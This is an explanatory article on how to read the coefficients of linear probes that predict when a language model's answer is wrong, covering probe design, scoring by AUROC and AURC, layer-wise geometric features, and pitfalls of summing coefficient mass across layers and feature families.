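# Reading the coefficients of linear probes that predict model error: which layers and features carry the signal

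## What an error probe is and what its coefficients say

An error probe is a small statistical model that estimates, from the internal activity of a language model, the probability that the language model's answer is wrong. The language model itself stays frozen, meaning that nobody changes its parameters. A researcher runs it on some thousands of questions with known answers, records numbers from inside the network, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits a linear classifier that predicts the marks from the numbers. On new questions the probe needs no answer key. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, fitted such probes to the state of the network after it had processed a question but before it had generated a single word. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes fitted on trivia questions also predicted success on other sets of knowledge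 questions. (These probes predict correctness, not error, which only flips the sign of every coefficient.)

In practice, a system can use an error probe to pass its doubtful answers to a person. A linear probe also has one coefficient for each input, so when the inputs come from every layer of the network, the coefficients might show where errors form. Whether they do depends on what the inputs are and how the probe is fitted.

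### Inside the network

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer computes two updates for each token. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. The layer adds both updates to the vector it received, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes in one line:

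new state = old state + attention update + MLP update

The vector that accumulates these updates is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the view of it as a channel that all parts of the network share. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

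*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that the state after any layer equals the starting vector plus every update so far, and that no other channel carries information from layer to layer. Neighbouring layers therefore hold mostly the same content. A signal that appears at layer 12 is normally still there at layer 13, unless layer 13's update cancels it. This overlap causes much of the difficulty in reading coefficients.

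Activations are the numbers that the network computes for each token on the way to its output. Error probes often use the activations at the answer position, the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the probabilities for its answer. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, record only the MLP updates at that position, because earlier work had tied factual recall to the MLPs. The running state is the sum of these updates up to a given layer, and its value at the last layer is the endpoint. The running state is only part of the residual stream, because it leaves out the starting vector and everything that attention contributes. From the updates and the running state, they compute eleven measures of size and direction for each layer, which their probe takes as input.

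### From activations to a probability of error

In a multiple-choice test, the model's answer is the option with the highest probability, and the error label is 1 if that option differs from the answer key and 0 if it matches. Free-form answers need a judge to label them. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, used GPT-4.1 models for this and found that the judge matched human labels on 90.3% of the answers they checked. Roughly one label in ten was therefore wrong, and a probe fits the wrong labels too.

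Write z(x) for the list of inputs on question x. The probe is a logistic regression:

u(x) = sigmoid(w·z(x) + b), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here w·z(x) is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient, b is a constant, and u(x) is the estimated probability of error. The sigmoid's input, w·z(x) + b, is the log-odds of error, ln(u / (1 − u)). A coefficient is therefore the change in the log-odds when its input increases by one unit and all other inputs stay fixed.

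Suppose the log-odds of error for a question are −1, which is a probability of 27%. If an input with coefficient 0.7 rises by one unit, the log-odds rise to −0.3, the odds roughly double (e^0.7 is about 2.01), and the probability rises to 43%. If the log-odds started at 3, the same increase would move the probability from 95.3% to 97.6%. Each one-unit increase in the input adds 0.7 to the log-odds, but the resulting change in probability depends on the starting log-odds.

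A coefficient also depends on the units of its input. If an input is measured in units ten times as large, its coefficient grows tenfold, though the network hasn't changed. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) follows the common practice of standardising each input, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that "one unit" is one standard deviation for every input. There is no similar fix for the condition "with all other inputs held fixed". If layers 12 and 13 carry nearly the same content, there may be hardly any questions on which one changes and the other doesn't.

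Eusebi and colleagues fit their probe with a class-balanced loss, which gives the errors as a group the same total weight as the correct answers. If the model errs on 10% of questions, each error counts nine times as much as a correct answer, and a question with a true error probability of 10% gets a u(x) of about 50%. The weighting preserves the ranking of questions, but u(x) can no longer be read as the frequency of error.

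Probes over many layers also have a great many inputs. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) concatenates three layers on four passes through the network, which gives 24,576 inputs per answer. An unrestrained fit on a few thousand examples would latch on to accidents in the data, so researchers add a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares. Take two coefficients, 2 and 0.1. Setting the small one to zero lowers the L1 penalty by 0.1 but the L2 penalty by only 0.01. L1 thus pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, while L2 shrinks them all and rarely eliminates any. An elastic net mixes the two:

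penalty = λ × [ρ × (sum of absolute values) + (1 − ρ) × (sum of squares)]

where λ sets the overall strength and ρ the share of L1 (some versions halve the squared part). Eusebi and colleagues tried 64 combinations of strength and mixture for each probe and kept the one that did best on validation questions. The mixture also influences how the fit divides weight among inputs that overlap.

### Scoring a probe

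The model's own confidence is a baseline for any error probe, and it needs no extra training. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability that the model gives its chosen answer. If options A to D get 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the MSP is 0.70 and the matching error score is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. How well this score predicts error varies a lot by model, and so does the room for a probe to improve on it. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) reports that on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, MSP had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B and only 0.65 for Qwen3-8B. The best probe-based scores reached 0.81 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen.

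AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5 on average. Suppose five answers have error scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and the answers at 0.4 and 0.9 are wrong. Two errors and three correct answers make six pairs. The error at 0.9 outscores all three correct answers and the error at 0.4 outscores two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

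AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, fits the triage use more closely. To compute it, we sort the answers from most to least trusted, keep the first one, then the first two, and so on, and average the error rates of the kept sets. In the example those rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, with an average of 0.197. Lower is better, but a perfect ranking of the same five answers would still score 0.13 because the last two sets would include errors. AURC depends on both the quality of the ranking and the accuracy of the model, so it works well for comparing two scores on the same model but poorly for comparing models. Eusebi and colleagues use it to compare scores on the same model and report it multiplied by 100. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, it is 50.5 with MSP and 28.7 with their probe.

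### One layer at a time, or all at once

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks. These probes predicted what was in the picture, not whether the network had got it wrong. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Goel and colleagues apply the same design to language models. The result is a curve of accuracy against depth, which compares layers without using the coefficients.

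A joint probe, such as that of Eusebi and colleagues, takes inputs from all layers in one fit, so each layer's coefficients depend on the other layers included. Kyriakou and colleagues use a smaller version that learns one weight per layer, averages the layers' states using those weights, and applies a single linear classifier to the average.

Some error probes work in two stages. Dakhmouche and colleagues fit linear models that predict each layer's activations from those of the previous layer, with one set fitted on questions the language model answered correctly and another on questions it got wrong. For a new question, they score how well each set fits at every layer, then use a sparse regression to predict correctness from the scores. The regression's coefficients apply to these scores, not to the activations. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, instead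 select the five layers whose separate probes do best in cross-validation and average those probes' outputs with equal weights, which leaves no layer coefficients to interpret.

The accuracy curve and the joint coefficients measure different things, though people readily treat both as measures of a layer's importance. A toy case with two layers shows the difference. Suppose each layer supplies one input, either 0 or 1, and the second layer only copies the first layer's value. The model gets 40 of 50 questions wrong when the value is 1, and 10 of another 50 wrong when it is 0. A probe on either layer alone classifies 80% of the questions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.80 and a coefficient of about 2.77.

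When a probe uses both layers together, the data determine only the sum of their coefficients. Putting 2.77 on the first layer and 0 on the second fits exactly as well as the reverse and has the same L1 penalty. If the second layer's value is recorded as 0 or 3 instead of 0 or 1, it decodes errors as well as before but needs a coefficient of only 0.92, so an L1 penalty puts all the weight on the second layer and sets the first layer's coefficient to zero. The accuracy curve is then flat, while the coefficient profile has a single spike. Both are correct, because the curve measures what a probe can decode from each layer alone, while the profile measures what each layer adds once the probe has the others.

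Real networks come close to this. With Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Lee and colleagues found five consecutive layers that each scored above 0.93. Across all their models and datasets, averaging five layers gave a mean AUROC of 0.954, against 0.952 for the best single layer. When layers are this interchangeable, a joint fit can put its weight almost anywhere among them with little loss in performance.

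Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found an early example of this mismatch when they studied the 24-layer text encoder BERT-large on grammatical and semantic labels. For many tasks, adding layers one by one brought the largest gains in layers 1 to 7, but the weights learned over all layers were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) found that a layer sometimes did worse alone than the one before it but still improved the combination of layers, presumably because it had lost some old information and gained some new.

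The most direct test comes from audio. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024) compared each layer's learned weight with that layer's performance alone. Across five tasks, the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.69 to 0.71, even with all layers on a common numerical scale. For speaker identification, the largest weight did not fall on the best layer in either network. These are averaging weights on speech tasks, not logistic coefficients on error labels, so the figures don't carry over to error probes, but an error probe's coefficients may also be a poor guide to how well each layer performs alone.

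The size of a layer's weight and the effect of removing that layer sometimes do agree. In the probes of Kyriakou and colleagues, removing the layers with larger weights tended to hurt performance most. But a probe with fixed, equal weights performed about as well, and removing layers from that probe identified the same middle layers as important, so the learned weights weren't needed to find them.

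### Three claims a coefficient might support

A reader might draw any of three conclusions from a large coefficient on a layer 20 feature, and each needs different evidence: that the feature predicts error, that layer 20 contains the error signal, or that the model uses that signal when it produces its answer.

Comparing a probe's performance with and without a feature, on questions outside the training set, tests whether the feature helps prediction. The choice of label matters too, because a probe can detect something that looks like error and still be useless for predicting error. Goel and colleagues planted a wrong intermediate result in chains of arithmetic and trained probes to detect it. The probes did so with an AUROC above 0.98, but when used to separate the chains that ended in a wrong answer from those that recovered, they scored between 0.47 and 0.53.

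A probe trained on one layer alone, and again tested on fresh questions, can show whether that layer contains the signal. The layer's coefficient in a joint probe can be zero even if the layer contains the signal, as the two-layer case shows. It can also be large when the layer doesn't, because an input can also get weight by cancelling noise in another input.

Use is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires changing the activations and seeing whether the answer changes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined small networks trained on balanced brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth from the activations, but deleting the directions the probes relied on barely altered what the networks did. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer on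 74% of the trials where the model had given a wrong one. A model can also use information that probes recover poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. Probes could recover little about the count from some middle-layer activations, but replacing those activations with ones from another image flipped the network's answer.

Eusebi and colleagues write that their coefficients trace "which layers commit prematurely", which is a claim about how the model reaches an answer. A regression on recorded activations supports a narrower claim, that certain measurements at certain layers help predict which answers are wrong.

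## Describing each layer with a few measurable features

A probe on the raw activations of every layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 coefficients, one per input. A reader learns almost nothing from a large coefficient on, say, dimension 1,207 of layer 20, because nobody knows what that dimension measures, and it may not measure anything in particular. Some researchers therefore replace the dimensions with a few clearly defined numbers per layer, such as how large the layer's update is or how sharply it changes direction.

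### Why one dimension means little

The parts of a network read from the residual stream and write to it through matrices. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that one could rotate the whole stream and build the reverse rotation into the matrices. The network would then compute the same function, even though every coordinate had changed. When they rotated a trained model this way, its loss barely changed.

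Rotating a layer's dimensions also changes a probe's coefficients. If a probe on two dimensions has coefficients 1 and 0, then after a 45-degree rotation, a probe with coefficients of about 0.71 and 0.71 makes the same predictions. Whether the signal is in one dimension or two therefore depends on the coordinate system. The L2 penalty is 1 in both cases, but the L1 penalty rises from 1 to 1.41, so fitting with an L1 penalty may produce a probe that makes different predictions after the rotation.

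In practice the coordinates aren't fully interchangeable. In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found extreme values in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions of a typical layer. They tentatively attribute these values to the training algorithm, Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient separately, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. That may explain why some dimensions have such large values, but it doesn't imply that those dimensions represent anything in particular.

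Dimension numbers don't carry over between models either. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different random starting points. McCann fitted a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, to one copy. It reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than always guessing their average would, but a single rotation restored nearly all of its accuracy. Dimension 1,207 in one copy therefore doesn't correspond to dimension 1,207 in another, let alone in a model from another family.

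The rotation argument doesn't cover the neurons inside an MLP. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating them would change what the network computes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, so a probe on MLP neurons might have more readable coefficients. However, the rotation argument does cover the updates that MLPs add to the residual stream, because those are in the stream's coordinates.

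An accurate probe can rank dimensions badly even when single dimensions are meaningful. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, trained probes to detect grammatical attributes such as number and gender in a multilingual text encoder. They ranked a layer's 768 dimensions by several methods, including the size of a linear probe's weights, and refitted probes on the top dimensions from each ranking. With only a few dimensions, the linear probe did better using another method's choice than using the ones it had given the largest weights. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, one type of probe with a random or even a reversed ranking beat another type with its own best ranking.

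### Eleven features of a path

Rotation doesn't change lengths or angles, so a feature computed only from them has the same value in every rotated coordinate system. Eusebi and colleagues build all their features this way. They treat the MLP updates at the answer position as the steps of a path, where mₖ is the update at layer k, sₖ is the running state after that step, and E is the endpoint. ‖m‖ is the length of a vector m, T is the total length of all the steps, and μ is their average length. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

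| Family | Feature at layer k | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth distribution | Relative update magnitude | ‖mₖ‖ / μ | Size of this update against the average one |
| | Cumulative path fraction | (‖m₁‖ + … + ‖mₖ‖) / T | Share of the path's length covered so far |
| Local shape | Consecutive cosine | cos(mₖ₋₁, mₖ) | Whether successive updates point the same way |
| | Curvature | 1 − cos(mₖ₋₁, mₖ) | How sharply the path turns |
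| | Update-state alignment | cos(mₖ, sₖ₋₁) | Whether the update reinforces or opposes the running state |
| Relation to endpoint | Direction to final | cos(sₖ, E) | Whether the running state already points towards the endpoint |
| | Update to final | cos(mₖ, E) | Whether this update points towards the endpoint |
| | Signed final support | (mₖ · E) / (‖mₖ‖ ‖E‖) | The same quantity, written as a projection |
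| | Contradictory support | max(0, −cos(mₖ, E)) | How strongly the update opposes the endpoint, if it does |
| | Orthogonal mass fraction | √(1 − cos²(mₖ, E)) | Length of the update's sideways part, relative to the whole update |
| Efficiency | Cumulative coherence | ‖sₖ‖ / (‖m₁‖ + … + ‖mₖ‖) | Net distance from the start against distance travelled |

Doubling every update changes none of these values, so researchers can compute the same features for models of different sizes. The first layer has no earlier update, so Eusebi and colleagues set its consecutive cosine to 1 and its curvature and update-state alignment to 0. Some features duplicate others exactly. For example, signed final support always equals update to final. The paper's formula for the probe's input gives ten features per layer, not eleven.

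Two paths of three steps in a plane, both ending at (3, 0), show how the features behave. The straight path takes the step (1, 0) three times. The other takes the steps (3, 4), (3, −4) and (−3, 0), so its running state goes from (3, 4) past the endpoint to (6, 0), then back to (3, 0). Its steps have lengths 5, 5 and 3, so T = 13 and μ = 4.33.

| Feature | Straight path, layers 1 / 2 / 3 | Path that doubles back, layers 1 / 2 / 3 |
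|---|---|---|
| Relative update magnitude | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1.15 / 1.15 / 0.69 |
| Cumulative path fraction | 0.33 / 0.67 / 1 | 0.38 / 0.77 / 1 |
| Consecutive cosine | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / −0.28 / −0.60 |
| Update-state alignment | 0 / 1 / 1 | 0 / −0.28 / −1 |
| Direction to final | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.60 / 1 / 1 |
| Update to final | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.60 / 0.60 / −1 |
| Contradictory support | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
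| Orthogonal mass fraction | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.80 / 0.80 / 0 |
| Cumulative coherence | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 0.60 / 0.23 |

The update-state alignment at layer 2 is the dot product of the second update and the running state, 3 × 3 + (−4) × 4 = −7, divided by the product of their lengths, 5 × 5, which gives −0.28. At layer 3 the update points in the opposite direction to the running state, so the alignment is −1. The cumulative coherence ends at 3/13, or about 0.23, because the path is 13 units long and ends 3 units from its start.

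Direction to final doesn't show the overshoot, because a cosine ignores length. It is already 1 at layer 2, when the running state is twice its final length. Update to final shows the reversal at layer 3. The orthogonal mass fraction is easy to misread as a share. An update with a cosine of 0.6 to the endpoint has an orthogonal fraction of 0.8, not 0.4, because the squares of the two values add up to 1.

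Seven of the eleven features at layer k also depend on later layers, because μ, T and E are computed from the whole path. The other four, which are the three local-shape features and cumulative coherence, use nothing beyond layer k. If the last step of the doubling path were (−3, −3) instead of (−3, 0), the endpoint would move, and direction to final at layer 1 would drop from 0.60 to −0.14 even though nothing had changed at layer 1. A large coefficient on direction to final at layer 5 can therefore reflect something that happens at layer 30.

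Lengths and angles are also sensitive to outlier dimensions. If one coordinate out of 1,280 is 20 times as large as each of the others, it makes up about a quarter of the vector's squared length and has a correspondingly large effect on every cosine.

### How well the features predict error

The probe gets each feature twice, once as it is and once multiplied by MSP, so that the weight of a sharp turn, for example, can depend on how confident the model is. For a model with 32 layers, that comes to 640 inputs. The cumulative path fraction at the last layer is 1 for every question, so its product with MSP equals MSP, which isn't included as a separate input. The probe can therefore use the model's confidence alone if the path adds no information.

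Eusebi and colleagues tested this design on nine instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and on five datasets of 10,000 four-option questions each. For each model and dataset, they used 65% of the questions for training, 15% for validation to choose the elastic-net penalty, and 20% for testing, with the same error rate in each part. Ten of the 64 penalties they tried were pure L1, and the rest mixed L1 and L2, with L1's share ranging from 10% to 95%. After choosing a penalty, they refitted the probe on the training and validation questions together. This produced 45 separate probes, whose penalties may differ considerably.

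The probe had a lower AURC than MSP on 41 of the 45 pairs. The largest gain was the 21.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, and none of the four losses exceeded 0.2. The gains vary far more by dataset than these totals suggest:

| Dataset | Task | Median gain over MSP | Range over nine models | Models on which the probe equals or beats a full-activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 2.0 | −0.2 to 21.8 | 4 |
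| CosmosQA | Reading comprehension | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.8 | 3 |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense inference | 1.7 | 0.3 to 5.3 | 3 |
| HaluDial | Choosing a reply in a dialogue | 5.4 | 3.9 to 11.5 | 0 |
| HaluSum | Choosing a summary | 16.5 | 9.7 to 21.1 | 0 |

The gains were largest where MSP did worst, with a rank correlation of 0.78. That correlation is partly arithmetic, because an AURC of 1.5 can't fall by 10 points. Each result comes from a single random split with 2,000 test questions, so differences of a few tenths of a point, including most of those on CosmosQA, are weak evidence either way.

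The full-activation probe in the last column is a small neural network that takes the hidden states of all layers. Eusebi and colleagues call it the ceiling and report that their probe "matches or outperforms" it on 24 of the 45 pairs. The count is 24 if a deficit of up to one AURC point is considered a match, and 10 otherwise. On HaluSum, where the features help most, the full-activation probe is ahead for every model, by 2.8 to 14.5 points. For DeepSeek-7B on that dataset, the features recover only about half of what the larger probe gains over MSP. The coefficients can't describe the other half, which might lie in parts of the residual stream that the MLP path leaves out or in nonlinear patterns that no linear probe can use.

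A related design outperformed a probe on raw activations. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) look for factual errors in single steps of a model's medical reasoning. They use two features per layer: how much the hidden state changes direction between that layer and the next, and how far it moves, each relative to its total change over the chosen layers. This gives 50 inputs for Llama-3.1-8B. The AUROC on held-out medical questions was 0.753, compared with 0.743 for a probe on the hidden states of all layers. The gap was wider on biology questions unlike the training data, at 0.793 compared with 0.741. However, their probe is a neural network with two hidden layers, so it has no single coefficient for each feature.

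### Why prediction comes first

Any fit returns coefficients, even a fit to randomly shuffled labels. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) argue in *Interpretable machine learning* that information extracted from a model that fits the data poorly is unlikely to be accurate. They also argue against interpreting a sparse set of coefficients that changes when the data change slightly.

For DeepSeek-67B on CosmosQA, the error probe has an AURC of 1.50, compared with 1.49 for MSP. Since the probe has access to MSP, its coefficients may describe little more than an indirect way of computing this confidence score. On HaluSum, the same model's AURC falls from 31.4 with MSP to 11.3 with the probe, so those coefficients do describe information that MSP lacks.

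MSP is also a fairly weak baseline. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a stronger one from everything available outside the network, including the answer's text, the prompt, token scores and agreement among repeated samples. Adding hidden states raised its AUROC by about 0.004 on one task and 0.039 on another. A probe can thus predict error well even when most of its information is already available in the question and the answer.

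Good prediction doesn't show that a feature's name explains its success, either. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) defined eight directions in activation space for styles of reasoning, such as planning or verifying, and measured how strongly a model's activations pointed along each one as it worked through a problem. They used these measurements to predict correctness with an L1-penalised logistic regression. In one model, the largest coefficient, −0.74, was for the "monitor" direction at the final step. They took this to mean that a model still checking its work at the end tends to be wrong. But random directions predicted correctness about as well as the named ones, so although the activations did carry information about correctness, the probe's performance doesn't support the explanation about monitoring.

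Eusebi and colleagues compare their probe with MSP, with the full-activation probe and with a version that lacks MSP, but not with a probe on an equal number of arbitrary summaries of each layer. The formulas define what "curvature" measures, so its meaning is more certain than that of a persona direction, but many other summaries of the same updates might predict error equally well.

The best choice of summary also depends on the subject. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) compared several geometric statistics as detectors of wrong answers. For the most serious errors, two statistics based on hidden states did best in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.92, while one based on attention did best in history, with 0.75. The best layer depended more on the subject than on the statistic. A probe that leaves out attention may therefore miss the most useful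 signal in some subjects, and one could not tell this from its coefficients.

### Surprise at each layer

Dakhmouche and colleagues measure how surprising the change at each layer is. Their method, the Bayesian Linear Lens, uses the pairs of linear models described earlier, with one model for correct answers and one for wrong answers. Each model predicts a bell curve for how much an activation will change at the next layer, which gives a probability density for the observed change. The input to the error probe is either the negative log of that density, which is large for surprising changes, or the log ratio of the densities under the two models.

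Suppose the model for correct answers predicts a change of 0.2 and the model for wrong answers predicts 0.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the observed change is 0.7. The log ratio is (0.1² − 0.5²) / (2 × 0.3²) = −1.33. The change is about 3.8 times as probable under the model for wrong answers, which is evidence of error.

This calculation is repeated for every activation at every layer after the first, which gives 126,976 features for Llama-3.1-8B. To keep the fit manageable, Dakhmouche and colleagues give the elastic net only the 100 features that individually relate most strongly to correctness. This filter sets all other coefficients to zero, including those of features that help only in combination with others. Each feature still belongs to a single dimension of the residual stream. A reader can look up which layers the selected features come from, but can't say how they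 differ from the other features in the same layer.

The method predicts well where MSP is weak. It raised the AUROC on Qwen3-8B by a large margin, to 0.829, and on SmolLM3-3B from 0.743 to 0.770. The gain on Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.003, and the gain on Ministral-8B wasn't statistically significant. A probe on the raw activations, with the same filter and kind of regression, also reached 0.829 on Qwen3-8B.

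Dakhmouche and colleagues also tried a much simpler version that ignores the previous layer and measures only how typical each change is of correct or wrong answers in general. It matched the full method on Qwen3-8B (0.829) and did slightly better on SmolLM3-3B (0.773). On Llama-3.1-8B, its scores correlated at 0.96 with those of the full method. The step from one layer to the next therefore seems to add almost nothing to the prediction, so a large coefficient is weaker evidence of a faulty step than it might appear.

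### Similarity between decoded layers and the output

In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) predict whether a tool call, a command that a language model writes to run outside software, is correct. After the model has written the command, their method, MICE (model-internal confidence estimators), converts the states at each earlier layer directly into tokens readable as text, as if that layer were the last. A separate language model then scores how similar each layer's text is to the final command. For a model with 32 layers, this gives 31 similarity scores. MICE also uses the model's own confidence, which is the product of the probabilities of the command's tokens.

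The idea is that a command that takes shape gradually over the second half of the network deserves more trust than one that changes drastically in the last few layers. The decoded text roughly follows this pattern. It looks random in the first two thirds of the layers, then gets closer and closer to the final command, though it still changes substantially in the last layer.

Subramani and colleagues trained two versions of MICE, a logistic regression and a random forest (which averages many decision trees), on 1,500 commands for 50 tools. They tested both versions on 750 more commands with three Llama models. Their main measure is the benefit of running only the commands that the estimate supports. A correct command earns 1, a skipped command earns 0 and a wrong command incurs a penalty. Averaged over all penalty levels, this benefit was nearly always significantly higher for both versions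 than for methods that only recalibrate the model's confidence.

Subramani and colleagues found that confidence was about twice as important as any other feature in the logistic regression and about three times as important in the random forest. The layer weights showed no obvious pattern, and the researchers suggest that the data may not have determined these weights. This is less surprising given how little the layer features improved the predictions. For Llama3-8B, a logistic regression on confidence alone scored an average of 0.120, and adding all 31 similarity scores raised this to 0.125.

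Removing half of the layers at a time gave somewhat clearer results. With confidence included, the second half was more useful than the first for Llama3-8B (0.124 against 0.122) and Llama3.1-8B (0.070 against 0.065). For Llama3.2-3B, the first half was more useful (0.072 against 0.064), and the random forests showed the same reversal.

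## Adding up coefficients by feature family and depth

The error probe of Eusebi and colleagues, for example, has 640 coefficients, which is too many to read one by one. Researchers add up the absolute values of the coefficients within a group, such as all features of one family or all features from the last quarter of the network, and report each group's share of the total. The sum of the absolute values is called the coefficient mass.

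The idea goes back at least to *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018). In that paper, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues trained logistic regressions with an elastic net to predict properties such as a word's part of speech from the activations of translation and language models. They sorted the neurons by absolute weight and kept the top ones until these made up a chosen percentage of the total "weight mass". Eusebi and colleagues calculate the same quantity for whole families of features.

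### The calculation

The procedure has five steps:

1. Standardise each input, using its mean and standard deviation over the training questions.
2. Fit the probe. Each feature at each layer now has a coefficient w on the feature itself (its direct effect) and a coefficient v on the feature multiplied by MSP (its confidence interaction).
3. Compute m = |w| + |v| for each feature at each layer.
4. Add up m within each family and within each range of depths, called a depth bin.
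5. Divide by M, the sum of m over all features and layers.

In a model with L layers, layer k has relative depth k/L, and the three usual summaries are:

family share = (sum of m over the family's features, at all layers) / M

depth share = (sum of m over all features, at the layers in the bin) / M

mean depth = (sum of m × k/L over all features and layers) / M

Here is a small case with four layers, two features and no interactions:

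| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Mass | Family share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative update magnitude | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 60% |
| Cumulative coherence | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 40% |
| Mass | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | |
| Depth share | 0% | 20% | 10% | 70% | | |

The mean depth is (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.4) / 2.0, or about 0.88. Two of the eight coefficients account for 70% of the mass.

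Mean depth has a precedent in the "center of gravity" that Tenney and colleagues computed for BERT, the average layer number weighted by the learned layer weights. Those weights are all positive and add up to 1, so taking absolute values is unnecessary. Tenney and colleagues also compared 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT and found that the important layers for a task were at roughly the same relative position in both, which gives some support for measuring depth as a fraction.

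Very different distributions of mass can have the same mean depth. In a 32-layer model, the mean depth is 0.52 if half the mass is on layer 1 and half on layer 32, or if every layer has the same mass. Tenney and colleagues therefore also reported how far the weights were from uniform. For some semantic tasks the weights were close to uniform, which makes the center of gravity a poor guide to where the information is.

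The depth of a coefficient also depends on how the researcher defined the feature. The cumulative path fraction at layer k is the sum of the relative update magnitudes up to layer k, divided by L. In a 32-layer model, replacing a coefficient of 3.2 on the path fraction at layer 16 with a coefficient of 0.1 on the relative update magnitude at each of layers 1 to 16 therefore leaves the predicted probability of error unchanged for every question (with both features in their original units). But it changes the mass from 3.2 at depth 0.5 to 1.6 at a mean depth of 0.27.

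### Why the units matter

Suppose one feature has a coefficient of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a coefficient of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 10. The first feature accounts for 98% of the sum of the absolute raw coefficients, and the second for 2%. But a change of one standard deviation moves the log-odds by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for the first feature and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the second. With standardised inputs, the shares are therefore 33% and 67%.

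Scikit-learn, the software library that Eusebi and colleagues used for their probe, gives a real example in its guide *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*. The model predicts the logarithm of wages. Union membership has the largest raw coefficient, 0.117 in absolute value, while a year of work experience has only 0.035. But experience has a standard deviation of about 12 years, whereas membership is either 0 or 1. Multiplied by the standard deviations, the coefficients are about 0.43 for experience and 0.045 for membership. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021), a paper on hospital data, uses the absolute standardised coefficient to measure importance in logistic regression because it has no units.

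The problem is worse for probes on raw activations, whose scale usually changes with depth. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the length of the residual stream vector grows exponentially over the layers in several language models, and that the matrices that write into the stream grow at a similar rate. In *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), the vector's length grew 4.4-fold over the analysed layers for Qwen3-8B-Base, 4.3-fold for GPT-2 small and only 1.5-fold for Gemma-2-2B. If the spread of the activations grows as much as their length, the coefficient for a signal at the end of Qwen's range would be 4.4 times smaller than for an equally strong signal at the start. The early layer would then have 81% of the two layers' combined raw mass.

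*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that most earlier work trained probes on raw activations. It standardises its activations because their variances differed substantially across layers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) computes the means and standard deviations on the training questions only and saves them with each probe. Readers need these values to interpret the probe later, because they define the size of one standard deviation.

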